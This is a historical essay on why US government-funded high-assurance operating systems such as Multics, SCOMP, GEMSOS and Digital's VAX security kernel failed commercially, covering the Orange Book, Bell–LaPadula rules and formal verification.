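# Why Government-Funded High-Assurance Computers of the 1970s to 1990s Failed Commercially

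## Shared computers, military secrets and the security kernel

A high-assurance computer is one whose builders can give an outside examiner strong evidence that its protections work. From about 1970 to the mid-1990s the United States government paid for research on such machines, bought a few of them, and wrote the standard it used to grade others. It wanted computers that would keep classified information safe even from hostile programs running on the same machine. The best-known results are Multics, an operating system that came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was sold by Honeywell; SCOMP, a smaller Honeywell machine; GEMSOS, from Gemini Computers; and a security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX computers and cancelled in 1990.

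Few customers bought these machines, and ordinary commercial systems replaced them. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) counts only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, that had passed evaluation in the government's top three grades by 1990. Lipner had worked on the problem himself, from the early 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research centre that advised the Air Force, and later at Digital. Participants and historians offer four main explanations of the failure: there were too few buyers, the military idea of security did not fit the way people work, the government undercut the market it hoped to create, and computing changed faster than anyone could prove or evaluate a system. A government that commissioned secure computers for artificial intelligence would have to ask which of these causes still apply. All four depend on the problem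 the machines were built to solve, which began when people started to share computers.

### Several users on one machine

Early computer centres ran programs in batches. Users handed in punched cards or tape, the computer ran one program after another, and users came back later for the output. Time-sharing, which engineers at MIT and elsewhere developed in the late 1950s and early 1960s, let several people use one computer simultaneously through separate terminals. By 1963 MIT's system could serve 24 users at once, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of computer security in the US military. Programmers could now correct a program at a terminal without waiting hours for each result. But different people's programs and data now shared the computer's main memory.

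At universities, engineers had to stop one program on a shared computer from overwriting another, but few people worried about colleagues reading their data. Each user decided who else could open their files and could change that decision later, an arrangement called discretionary access control. Under military secrecy rules, however, an officer who holds a Secret document may not show it to someone without a Secret clearance, however much the officer trusts that person. The equivalent on a computer is mandatory access control, in which the system compares labels on files with users' clearances, and no user can override the result.

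Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) described the military problem publicly at a computing conference in 1967. He argued that designers had to treat every user's program as hostile. Several products on the market already stopped one program from writing into another's memory, but not from reading it. This protected users from each other's mistakes but did not protect classified data. Peters also predicted that a properly designed secure operating system would probably cost at most 10 per cent more than one that was barely acceptable for shared use, though he had only sketched such a system at that point.

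The armed services had practical reasons to want one. Lipner describes two Air Force cases. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to plan those missions on its new mainframes while uncleared people used the same machines. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. Both wanted multilevel security, in which one computer holds information at several classifications and serves users with different clearances, without letting information leak to a lower level.

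### The Ware and Anderson reports

In 1967 a large defence contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it also used for a classified aircraft project. The Department of Defense found it had no policy for this. That October it set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, with members from the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, universities and defence contractors. Its findings, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), became known as the Ware report.

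Ware and his colleagues distinguished closed environments from open ones. In a closed environment, every user holds a clearance and works at a physically protected terminal on a protected line. They concluded that existing technology could make such a system acceptably secure. An open environment includes users without clearances, at unprotected terminals on unprotected lines, and they concluded that existing technology could not make a system secure under those conditions. They advised against putting classified information on an open system unless its operators could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. This was in effect a rejection of the open system that the Military Airlift Command wanted. They also warned that software safeguards alone would not be enough, and that designers were "still on the steep part of the learning curve".

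Ware's task force proposed that the computer keep a flag on each user, terminal and file, and refuse any job that tried to read a file flagged above the user's clearance. It expected that the computing industry would eventually have to supply suitable machines, and suggested sending the report to industry research groups. But the Pentagon classified the report Confidential. In his foreword to RAND's reissue of the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1979), Ware recalled that industry at large generally had no access to it. The report stayed classified until October 1975.

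Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division thought that Ware's group had listed problems but offered almost no solutions. Early in 1972 he commissioned a second study, which the consultant James P. Anderson ran with a panel of experts that included Lipner. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) focused on the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. The Air Force had already hired "tiger teams" to attempt this, and every known attempt had succeeded. Repairing the holes a team found could not show that a system was secure, since a team that then failed to break in might only have lacked skill. The panel concluded that designers had to build security in from the start because nobody could add it to a finished system.

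The panel estimated that the lack of multilevel systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed a research and development programme of $8 million. It attributed the loss to running separate computers for separate classifications, guarding remote terminals, and clearing every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine. Secure multilevel systems, it estimated, might cut the cost of operating the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40 per cent. The panel was asking for a budget when it made these estimates, and they cover only the Air Force's possible savings, not whether a bank or a manufacturer would pay for such systems. Lipner, who helped write the report, later found it surprising that it did not discuss the commercial computer industry, which had other customers to please. The panel assumed that once the research was done, the government would issue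 a request for proposals and capable suppliers would respond.

### The reference monitor and the security kernel

The technical idea in the Anderson report has outlasted its economic reasoning. Schell and the panel called it a reference monitor, a mechanism that sits between every program and anything the program might access. Lipner lists the panel's three requirements: the mechanism must check every access to information against a security policy, protect itself from tampering, and be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

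The hardest requirement to meet was smallness. Ware's task force had already observed that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every possible condition. If security depends on the whole operating system, a mistake anywhere in it may defeat that security, and no examiner can rule one out. Schell's answer was the security kernel, the small core of hardware and software that implements a reference monitor. It works as a kind of primitive operating system directly on top of the hardware, with the rest of the operating system outside it and users' programs outside that. To open a file, a program has to call one of the kernel's subroutines, and the kernel refuses any request that would break the security rules. Errors in the outer layers may still crash a program or lose work, but they cannot leak a secret, because those layers can reach files only through the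 kernel.

MITRE built a demonstration kernel for the PDP-11/45, a Digital minicomputer. It had about 20 subroutines and roughly 1,000 instructions, few enough for a determined examiner to read line by line. A small kernel also reduced the risk that an enemy agent on the programming team would plant a secret way in, because the few people who write a kernel are much easier to vet and watch than everyone who works on a full operating system. Later kernels were considerably more complex than MITRE's.

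### The Bell–LaPadula rules

A kernel needs an exact definition of what it must refuse. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the one that prevailed, in work for the Air Force at MITRE that began in 1972. In their first report, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), they wrote that they knew of no existing system that met their criteria, and that a model of security had to give absolute answers, not approximate or probable ones. They divided the contents of a computer into subjects, the running programs that act for users, and objects, which are mainly files. Every subject and object carries a label.

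The label has two parts, a level and a set of categories. The levels run upward from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. The categories mark subjects such as nuclear weapons, which a person may see only with a need to know. Write a label as (c, K), where c is the level and K the set of categories. Then (c₁, K₁) dominates (c₂, K₂) when c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ contains every category in K₂. There are two rules:

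- A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's label. This is "no read up".
- A subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's label. This is "no write down", which Bell and LaPadula called the *-property, pronounced "star property".

The first rule carries over from the paper system. A clerk with a Secret clearance may read Secret and Confidential files but not Top Secret ones. The second had no written counterpart, because the paper system trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into unclassified documents. A program can't be trusted in the same way because it may be a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job and, unnoticed, something else as well. Daniel Edwards of the NSA introduced the term.

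Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance runs a sorting program from a colleague who has no clearance and has hidden extra instructions in it. The program sorts the analyst's list, but it also opens a Secret file of ship movements. The read rule allows this because the program carries the analyst's Secret label. The program then tries to copy the contents into an Unclassified file that the colleague can open. Discretionary control would not stop the copy, because the program has all of the analyst's permissions. The kernel refuses the write under the second rule, because Unclassified does not dominate Secret. The program can still copy the ship movements into another Secret file or a Top Secret one, but the colleague can read neither. This protection works even if the analyst never notices the attack and no one inspects the program.

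Bell and LaPadula also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. A system that starts in a secure state stays secure if every change of state obeys the two rules and the owners' discretionary permissions. A kernel therefore needs to check only the next change, whatever came before it. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel which precisely followed such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never imagined. This strong claim depended on the kernel following the model exactly and the model covering every route by which information could travel.

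### Trusted subjects and covert channels

MITRE's own prototype soon led its builders to call the *-property "overly simple", because it restricts honest programs as tightly as Trojan horses. The standard example is the print spooler, the program that collects documents from users and queues them for the printers. It needs a Top Secret label to handle Top Secret documents, but with that label it may not write to the queue for Secret or Unclassified documents, because that would be writing down. An installation could buy a separate printing path for every classification, but in practice designers made the spooler a trusted subject, a program that may break the no-writing-down rule because its users rely on it not to leak.

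MacKenzie and Pottinger name file backup programs and network interfaces as further exceptions. With such exceptions, examining the kernel is no longer enough. An examiner must also establish that each of these programs will keep security levels apart, even under deliberate attack. The trusted computing base, meaning all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold, therefore grows well beyond the kernel.

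A covert channel passes information through a side effect that the access rules do not cover, so no program breaks a rule. File locks can provide such a channel, because most shared systems stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both open an Unclassified file, which the Top Secret program may read but not write to. The Top Secret program opens the file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. The uncleared program tries to write to the file at agreed moments, recording a 1 if the system refuses and a 0 if the write goes through. A Trojan horse running at Top Secret can therefore leak a document one binary digit at a time without violating the *-property. If the two programs managed ten digits a second, a page of 3,000 characters at eight digits each would take 40 minutes.

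Other channels use time. One program can keep the processor busy until a particular moment, and a second program can note when it gets its turn. Other users on the machine add noise, so such channels are usually slow. Designers could not remove them all, because programs had to share something, and hiding the sharing slowed the computer for everybody. A team that built a kernel for IBM's System/370 mainframes concluded that the best it could do was to reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths", which meant judging how fast a leak could be tolerated, even though the security model allowed none.

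### The Orange Book

Until the late 1970s the government paid contractors to build secure systems. Stephen Walker, who moved from the Pentagon's research agency to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, shifted the policy towards commercial products. Manufacturers would build secure computers as part of their normal range, and a government centre would grade them. That centre opened inside the NSA in 1981 and later became the National Computer Security Center (NCSC). Its grading criteria appeared in August 1983, and the Pentagon then made a revised version a defence standard, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book.

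The Orange Book separated two kinds of requirement, features and assurance. Features are a system's protections, such as passwords, labels or a log of who opened which file. Assurance is the reason to believe that those protections work. A system could have every required feature and still deserve no trust because nobody had examined how its makers built it. The table below lists what each class adds to the class beneath it. It draws on the criteria and on the official class summaries reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991).

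| Class | Features it adds | Assurance it adds |
|---|---|---|
| D, Minimal Protection | None; the class for systems that failed evaluation for a higher one | None |
| C1, Discretionary Security Protection | Login with a password or similar; discretionary access control | Tests for obvious ways round the protections |
| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Access control down to the single user; audit log; no leftover data in reused storage | Search for obvious flaws in the isolation of users and the audit data |
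| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Labels; mandatory access control under both Bell–LaPadula rules | Informal statement of the security model; expert analysis of design and code; removal of every flaw found |
| B2, Structured Protection | Access control over all subjects and objects; stronger login; support for separate administrator and operator functions | Formal security model; clear separation of protection-critical parts; work on covert channels; strict control of changes |
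| B3, Security Domains | Security administrator; alarms for security events; recovery procedures | A trusted computing base that meets the reference monitor requirements and excludes all inessential code |
| A1, Verified Design | None | Formal specification of the design, with proof that it agrees with the model; secure delivery to the customer |

A "high-assurance system" is one built for B2, B3 or A1. As the table shows, grades up to B1 depend mostly on adding functions to a product and testing them, so a manufacturer can often start from an operating system already on sale. From B2 upward, the way the system is built matters more, and the manufacturer may have to start over. B3 and A1 systems have the same functions, and all the extra expense of A1 goes into evidence that the system is secure.

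In a 1979 MITRE draft, Grace Nibaldi had proposed extensive mandatory controls at every evaluated level except the lowest. The NCSC added C1 and C2 as something of a concession, because most commercial products had no such controls. Its staff expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up as the market grew, and they called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. The scheme depended on their belief, reported by Lipner, that vendors would rush to build such systems and that customers would buy them.

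The drafters also relaxed the requirements for proof. A design proof shows that a specification, a precise description of what the system should do, obeys the security model. A code proof shows that the program does what the specification describes. A1 required manufacturers to supply only a design proof, using software tools that the NCSC had approved. All three drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, which required formal verification down to the source code and a development team with security clearances. The published version replaced A2 with a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1, and the government never added the class.

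The reason was the labour that verification required. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate, based on an early network security project, that a trained specialist could produce two to six verified lines of code a day and that there were fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, the project's program of just over 4,000 lines would have taken one person roughly 670 to 2,000 working days, and the kernels then under consideration were considerably larger. Researchers at the University of California at Los Angeles had tried to verify a kernel for a PDP-11 in the late 1970s and stopped after 35 to 40 per cent of it.

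Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading automatic theorem provers, thought the compromise worthless. In 1985 they called it a "travesty of mathematical proof", because verifying a design gives no reason to trust the running program until someone has shown that the program implements the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification. They were right that a design proof cannot catch a flaw introduced between specification and program. Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics and then on secure systems at the research institute SRI, defended design proofs on practical grounds. He argued that a code proof is no use if the specification is wrong, and that looking for design flaws gave the quickest results. He also doubted that anyone could prove a whole system before it changed. In his experience,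 by the time evaluators had finished with a product, the vendor was three or four versions ahead.

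## The systems that were built and what became of each

In the late 1960s, well before the government had a standard for secure computers or any evaluators, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded a secure time-sharing system called ADEPT-50. The System Development Corporation (SDC), a company spun off from RAND, built it for a standard IBM mainframe. ADEPT-50 labelled files by a "high-water mark", giving each file the classification of the most secret material that the job creating it had touched. Several defence programmes considered using it. In 1969 a team from MITRE and the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division reviewed the system, judged its risks and limitations too great, and advised the Air Force to look at other research projects or at commercial products. The programmes that had planned to use ADEPT-50 wound down, and so did SDC's work on it. Lipner sees this as an early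 sign of the later move away from operating systems that the government developed for itself.

### Multics

The Air Force then turned to Multics. ARPA had paid for its development at MIT, where engineers planned it from 1965 as a "computer utility", one large machine that many organisations would share. Some of those organisations might be competitors, so the designers aimed from the start to protect users from each other. Honeywell sold and supported the finished system. In February 1972 the Electronic Systems Division picked it as a candidate for the Air Force's Pentagon data centre, which wanted both fast interactive computing and multilevel security.

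Multics had unusually strong protection built into its hardware. It divided memory into segments, each with its own permissions, and ran programs in concentric layers of privilege called rings. The supervisor, the most trusted part of the operating system, ran in ring 0, and users' programs ran further out. *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective by Karger and Schell, explains why Multics suffered almost no buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, an attacker feeds a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, often with the attacker's own instructions. The Multics processor would not execute instructions from memory marked as data. An address that ran off the end of one segment caused an error instead of reaching the next. A program's stack, where it keeps the addresses it must return to, grew in the direction that made an overflow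 spill into unused space. Most of Multics was written in PL/I, which also helped prevent overflows because it gives every piece of text a maximum length and cuts off whatever exceeds it.

When the Air Force proposed a research project to improve Multics security for the Pentagon, Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough already. Schell and Paul Karger, a second lieutenant who had worked on Multics as an MIT undergraduate, set out to show that it was not.

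The two men worked as outsiders, using ordinary computer time that the Air Force bought on MIT's Multics and on Honeywell's own system in Phoenix, with no privileged accounts on either. Like any user of the MIT system, they could read the Multics source code. They first debugged their attack programs on a duplicate Multics at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, so the attack on MIT's machine would leave at most one oddity in its records. The main record that Multics kept at the time was the date each file had last changed, and they altered those dates. They locked the passwords they obtained in a safe approved for Top Secret papers.

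Their report appeared in June 1974, after Honeywell and MIT had repaired the flaws it described. They concluded that nobody could certify Multics as secure and that the Air Force should not let uncleared people use a Multics system that held classified data. But they found Multics significantly better designed than other systems of the time. They thought it was good enough for the Pentagon data centre, where every user would hold at least a Secret clearance, and a sound base for a better system.

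Karger and Schell's most important result concerned what they called a trap door, a hidden way past the protections that somebody plants in advance. They put one into the development system at MIT for Honeywell's new model, the 6180, inside a routine that controlled ring privileges. Honeywell distributed software from that system to its customers, and when Karger and Schell checked the Pentagon's own machine, they found their trap door on it. It was harmless as it stood, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Their published report contained a hint about the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when one routine returned an unexpected error during an intensive security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer.

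An enemy could therefore get code into a secure military computer without touching it, by corrupting the supplier's master copy and letting the supplier deliver it. Testing was unlikely to catch this. The two men had planted another trap door on the older 645 model that opened only for someone who supplied a particular key, which testers had almost no chance of guessing. They also described an attack that would be harder to detect. Someone could alter the PL/I compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, to insert a trap door whenever it compiled the operating system and to copy the alteration into every new version of itself. The trap door would never appear in the operating system's source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award paper, crediting the idea to an "unknown Air Force document".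 The Orange Book's A1 class required manufacturers to control their compilers strictly to guard against this kind of attack.

Honeywell announced in a press release that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. Karger and Schell call the release inaccurate, and Honeywell had not cleared it before publication, although its contract required this. But the company did agree to do the work it had earlier turned down, and under an Air Force contract it added labels, mandatory access control based on the Bell–LaPadula model, and much fuller audit records.

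Honeywell also included the labels in the standard product shipped to every Multics customer, a decision no other manufacturer copied. Multics application developers therefore had to make sure their programs worked under mandatory controls. Other companies later sold labelled versions of their operating systems as optional extras, and many application developers did not know the options existed. Karger and Schell thought none of those systems worked as well with applications as Multics did.

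The Pentagon data centre became a large Multics customer. In a staff newsletter of September 1982, reprinted in its *Scrap Book Vol. 2* (1982), Honeywell announced a $57.1 million Air Force award to fund the centre's Multics systems over their working life. The centre had 12 Multics processors and had recently ordered four more, and Honeywell expected further orders to make it the largest Multics installation in the world. According to the newsletter, the centre originally chose Multics because it could safely hold data at several classifications. The centre used Multics in the way Schell had thought acceptable, with no uncleared users on the machine.

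### Project Guardian

Adding labels to Multics did not change its underlying structure. In 1973 its ring 0 supervisor contained about 628 kilobytes of code and fixed data, far too much for anyone to analyse completely. Schell wanted to rebuild the system around a kernel, and he set up Project Guardian to do it. The Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell shared the cost, and Honeywell, MIT and MITRE did the work. Honeywell was also to build a small secure computer to handle traffic between the mainframe and its terminals.

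Air Force headquarters never fully funded the project. According to Lipner, some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may also have doubted whether the Air Force should pay to solve a problem shared by the whole Department of Defense. In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the service's computer security work, including Guardian.

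Karger and Schell write that the work the Air Force abandoned had been quite successful, had cost little by Pentagon standards, and had support from users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Lipner, who also took part, says that it stopped early in the design phase. The two accounts are compatible, because MITRE and Honeywell both completed top-level specifications of a Multics kernel in 1976, but nobody built the kernel. It is also uncertain which security class the finished system would have reached. Karger and Schell say that the project aimed at what later became class A1, whereas the 1982 version of the Orange Book gives the unbuilt system as its example of B3.

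Multics, with its labels but not restructured, received a B2 rating in 1985. This was unsurprising, since the drafters had modeled B2 on that same system. The NCSC also bought its own Multics, which hosted an online forum where evaluators and manufacturers argued about the criteria until 2000. In *TCSEC*, his notes for a conference talk, Smith (2013) reports that Schell and some NSA veterans told the audience that one Multics at the agency had run for 20 years without a security patch. Smith, an engineer who had worked on a later kernel, answered that he had used Multics systems that did get fixes, and that nobody had shown that the unpatched machine had remained secure.

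Honeywell stopped developing Multics in the mid-1980s, at about the time of the rating. Existing customers kept their machines for years, and the last one, at a Canadian defence site in Halifax, ran until 2000. Honeywell's largest customer had recently committed $57.1 million when development stopped, but even military demand on that scale did not persuade the company to design a successor.

### SCOMP

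After the Air Force withdrew from Project Guardian, Walker, then at ARPA, kept funding security research, and Honeywell finished the hardware for the project's small computer, the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). Honeywell turned it into a general-purpose minicomputer with a security kernel and an operating system similar to Unix. The company's government contracting organisation built SCOMP, not the part that developed commercial products.

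SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and another 10,000 lines of trusted C software was outside it. MITRE's demonstration kernel had needed only about 1,000 instructions, so even this small machine had a much larger trusted computing base than the early theorists had pictured. Honeywell's engineers proved that the design agreed with the Bell–LaPadula model, but they had to do much of the analysis by hand because the approved proof tools were slow and could not handle the whole specification. In 1985 SCOMP became the first system to receive an A1 rating.

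SCOMP's total sales were "under 30" and it never broke even, according to C. Bonneau, who was interviewed for MacKenzie and Pottinger's history. When Honeywell decided to move the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring at best 5 per cent more customers than a B3 rating. Honeywell did no more formal proof and aimed for B3.

That decision gave SCOMP the longest commercial life of any high-assurance operating system of the period. Honeywell and the companies that later took over the product sold its descendants as the XTS line of computers, which ran an operating system called STOP. Several versions passed evaluation in the 1990s. BAE Systems, a British defence company, was still selling STOP in 2014, and Lipner could find no other survivor. The product lasted after its makers gave up the proof that had made it unique. Customers who wanted a multilevel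 system apparently cared about the protections and some independent examination, but very few would pay for a proof.

### GEMSOS

Schell became deputy director of the NCSC when it opened and later joined Gemini Computers, a small California company. There he led the design of GEMSOS, a kernel meant for class A1. Multics and SCOMP had both depended on Honeywell's own machines, and Schell learned from this. GEMSOS ran on Intel's x86 processors, the family used in the personal computer. These processors have segments much like those of Multics. Mainstream operating systems almost never used them, but GEMSOS did, so it could get hardware protection from a chip already in mass production.

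The NSA certified GEMSOS at A1. Karger and Schell say that it was used successfully on the open Internet to manage the security of a virtual private network, a set of encrypted links across a public network. The paper they cite for this describes BLACKER, an NSA encryption system. By then Schell had a commercial interest in the kernel, because he was working at another company, Aesec, which tried to bring GEMSOS back to the market. In *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway*, Weissman and Levin (2011) still listed it among the relatively few accredited high-assurance platforms that could run software handling data at several classification levels. They also warned designers against writing their own platform, which would take years of work.

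GEMSOS ran on an ordinary processor and had completed its A1 evaluation, so its commercial failure is hard to blame on exotic hardware or the risk of failing an evaluation. However, it was only a kernel. Customers who wanted a database or mail program on top of it had to find somebody to build one, and few did.

### Seven government projects

Most of the other systems of the period came from research or military contracts. The table below lists seven of them and is based on Lipner, MacKenzie and Pottinger, and Smith.

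| System | Purpose | Who paid and who built it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSOS | Unix on top of a multilevel security kernel | ARPA; Ford Aerospace | Drafters of the Orange Book expected it to reach A1; no completed evaluation by 1990 |
| KVM/370 | Kernel for VM/370, IBM software that gives each user a simulated computer | ARPA; SDC | Also an expected A1 system; no completed evaluation by 1990 |
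| UCLA Data Secure Unix | Kernel for running Unix on a Digital PDP-11, without classification levels | ARPA; University of California at Los Angeles | Team stopped with code proof 35 to 40 per cent done |
| PSOS | A complete operating system with a formal specification | NSA; SRI | 400-page specification; proof unfinished in 1980 |
| AUTODIN II | Multilevel data network for the Department of Defense | Department of Defense; Western Union, with Ford Aerospace and SDC | Contract awarded in 1976; cancelled in 1982 |
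| BLACKER | Encryption and access control for the Defense Data Network | NSA; SDC | Begun in 1984; A1 rating in 1991 |
| LOCK | Hardware reference monitor for use in various computers | NSA; Honeywell, later Secure Computing | A1 evaluation never finished; used in military mail systems |

ARPA paid for KSOS, KVM/370 and the UCLA kernel, at least in part, after the Air Force cancelled its programme. Ford Aerospace and SDC intended their systems for real use, but both firms depended on government contracts and did not sell computers to the public. Even a working kernel from either firm would have needed a manufacturer to adopt, support and update it. In retrospect, Lipner thinks researchers had not yet tackled this step and perhaps had not fully seen how hard it would be.

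The SRI team that designed PSOS, the Provably Secure Operating System, chose not to use a security kernel because a kernel ties a system to one particular model of security. Neumann and his colleagues instead specified an entire operating system as a hierarchy of modules, and put considerable effort into proving that the most detailed specification obeyed the security model. Seven years into the project, they wrote that the initials might stand for a "potentially secure operating system" that somebody might some day prove.

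AUTODIN II was the first big practical system to depend on these ideas. In 1976 the Department of Defense compared two bids for a new data network. One team, which included the Arpanet's main contractor, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, proposed a similar network with encryption added. Western Union's team won with a design based on a security kernel and formal proof. The department's request for proposals had not properly defined "kernel" or said what formal specification required, and the parties ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". SDC's programmers did not understand the mathematical notation, so mathematicians took over the specifications, but the programmers finished first. The mathematicians then wrote their specification from the finished code, which defeated its purpose. The network received its security certification two and a half years late. In 1982 the department,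 by then also worried about the network's cost and whether it would survive an attack, cancelled it and went back to the Arpanet design with encryption.

SDC applied this lesson to BLACKER, a set of devices that encrypted traffic on the Defense Data Network and controlled which computers could communicate. It gave its programmers classes in the formal notation and made the proof team check the quality of all the design documents and, later, the code. Clark Weissman, who led the security work, reported that the team wrote and proved each specification about three times before it had the right amount of detail. The NCSC spent five years evaluating BLACKER.

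An episode that Weissman and Levin recount, apparently from BLACKER, is the best evidence in these histories that the proofs were useful. The customer wanted operators to be able to suspend the security rules in an emergency and restore them afterwards, which everyone thought harmless. With that change in the design, the team could no longer prove its security theorems, and the project stopped until somebody found out why. The solution was to let operators override the discretionary rules in an emergency while the mandatory rules stayed in force. The proofs then succeeded, and the customer was delighted.

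BLACKER was a network device for one government customer, and its A1 rating did not create a market for similar products. Weissman later led a project to build a comparable encryption gateway for any network that used Internet protocols. After seven years the team had a working prototype and had begun certification. Its managers then cut off funding, saying the product had no market. A few months later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that insurgents had used $26 software to intercept unencrypted video from American drones. Weissman and Levin present this as proof that the need was real. It does show a need, but the managers had asked whether anybody would order the gateway, and the armed forces would not have bought it to meet a need they had not yet recognised.

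LOCK, short for Logical Coprocessing Kernel, put the reference monitor in a hardware unit called SIDEARM, which manufacturers could in principle add to different computers. LOCK's developers were the first to apply noninterference, a stricter alternative to Bell–LaPadula, to a real system. Under noninterference, nothing that highly cleared users do may affect what less cleared users can see, so the rule also covers covert channels. To make the machine usable, the team wrote an imitation of Unix, called "Lockix", to run on top of it. Honeywell's LOCK division later became the Secure Computing Corporation.

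Smith, who joined LOCK in the early 1990s, puts the labour on its trusted computing base at 211,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of work for one person. The team completed its proofs and tests and delivered the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between classified networks and less classified ones. Military command centres used it, and Smith heard that some still did around 2007. The system never completed an A1 evaluation. The company had expected the NSA, which commissioned the project, to pay for one, but the NSA was not set up to do so. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to repeat the process with a more portable version. In Smith's opinion, the NSA chose SELinux instead, a version of the free operating system Linux with mandatory access control but no formal proof.

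According to Smith's figures from a 90-day study of the mail guard, the team that ran conventional tests found far more flaws than the team that did the formal analysis. Formal analysis finds breaches of the rules that analysts have written down, and a practical mail system can go wrong in many other ways. Schell told Smith that the numbers looked nothing like those from other A1 projects, BLACKER in particular, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith disagreed and noted that Schell had no documents to support the comparison. Most of the flaws counted would not have let a secret out, so the study is weak evidence against using formal methods to protect secrets. It does explain why a customer who wanted a reliable mail system might have preferred to spend the money on testing.

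### How many systems passed

Lipner tabulates 76 completed Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998. One was at C1, 32 were at C2 and 28 were at B1. Only 15 were at the high-assurance grades, with six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1. That is an average of one high-assurance evaluation a year, although the scheme's founders had regarded B2 and above as the interesting part of the work. Evaluators completed 28 of the 76 evaluations in 1994 and 1995.

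The number of different high-assurance operating systems that a customer could have bought was well below 15. Each evaluation applied to one version of a product, so a manufacturer that had a new version evaluated added another entry to the list. Versions of SCOMP completed several evaluations in the 1990s, and two of the six B2 results were for Secure Xenix, a version of Unix for the personal computer. IBM built Secure Xenix in the mid-1980s but did not want to go on marketing it, so it gave the system to Trusted Information Systems, a consultancy that Walker had founded. The list also includes products more limited than operating systems, such as a secure local network that received one of the B2 results. Digital was the last major manufacturer with a high-assurance system under evaluation, and it cancelled that system, its VAX kernel, in 1990. According to Lipner, nobody began a new system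 for B2 or above once the government had shifted its attention to C2 in the late 1980s.

The list is also a poor guide to how much each system was used. SCOMP had the highest possible rating but fewer than 30 sales. The Pentagon ran its labelled Multics for years before the NCSC rated it, and command centres relied on the LOCK mail guard without a completed evaluation. Government users who badly needed a multilevel system bought or commissioned one whether or not it was certified, and certification did not attract customers who felt no such need.

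Few manufacturers moved up the grades as the NCSC had expected. Smith later studied security products evaluated from 1984 to 2006 under the American scheme and its foreign counterparts and successors, and found that very few changed their level of assurance. Many manufacturers had only one evaluation done.

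## The VAX security kernel and why Digital cancelled it

Digital Equipment Corporation had an advantage over the defence contractors behind KSOS and KVM/370 because it made its own computers, the VAX minicomputers, and many customers already ran its operating system, VMS, on them. In mid-1979 it began planning to make the VAX more secure. By 1980 its engineers had a prototype of VMS with stronger access controls, and Digital later offered these improvements, some in VMS itself and some as an add-on. But VMS was still far too large to analyse completely.

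Paul Karger, who had attacked Multics for the Air Force, and Lipner had both moved to Digital by then. In 1981, at a Mexican restaurant in Palo Alto after a security symposium, they came up with the idea of putting a security kernel underneath VMS. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) recounts this origin and describes the resulting system. An initial design study concluded in 1982 that the idea was practical, and Digital spent most of the decade building it. Its engineers called the system the VAX security kernel, or VAX/SVS, and aimed for class A1.

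### A kernel underneath the operating system

Digital had already considered the more usual design, in which an emulator running on the kernel offers programs the same services as the old operating system. It rejected this design because an emulator for VMS would cost about as much to develop as VMS had. Digital would then have to update the emulator whenever VMS changed, which would cost too much for the "limited market for A1-secure systems". The emulated version would be slower than ordinary VMS and probably subject to export controls, so it could not replace VMS, and Digital would have to maintain both. Customers were also asking for Unix, which would need its own emulator.

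Karger's team chose a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one physical computer behave like several, each with its own operating system and simulated processor, memory and disks. The kernel had to imitate the VAX hardware, which was much simpler than VMS and changed much less often. Customers could run either VMS or ULTRIX, Digital's version of Unix, with their existing application programs. The team changed little in either system. The main addition was new device drivers, which took a few engineer-years, about as much work as Digital normally did to support a new VAX model.

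KVM/370 had used the same approach on IBM mainframes, but its builders had to keep at least half of IBM's original code. Many requests from a virtual machine were slowed because they went through a layer of that code before reaching the kernel. Digital's engineers wrote their kernel from scratch and let virtual machines call it directly, which made the kernel larger but faster.

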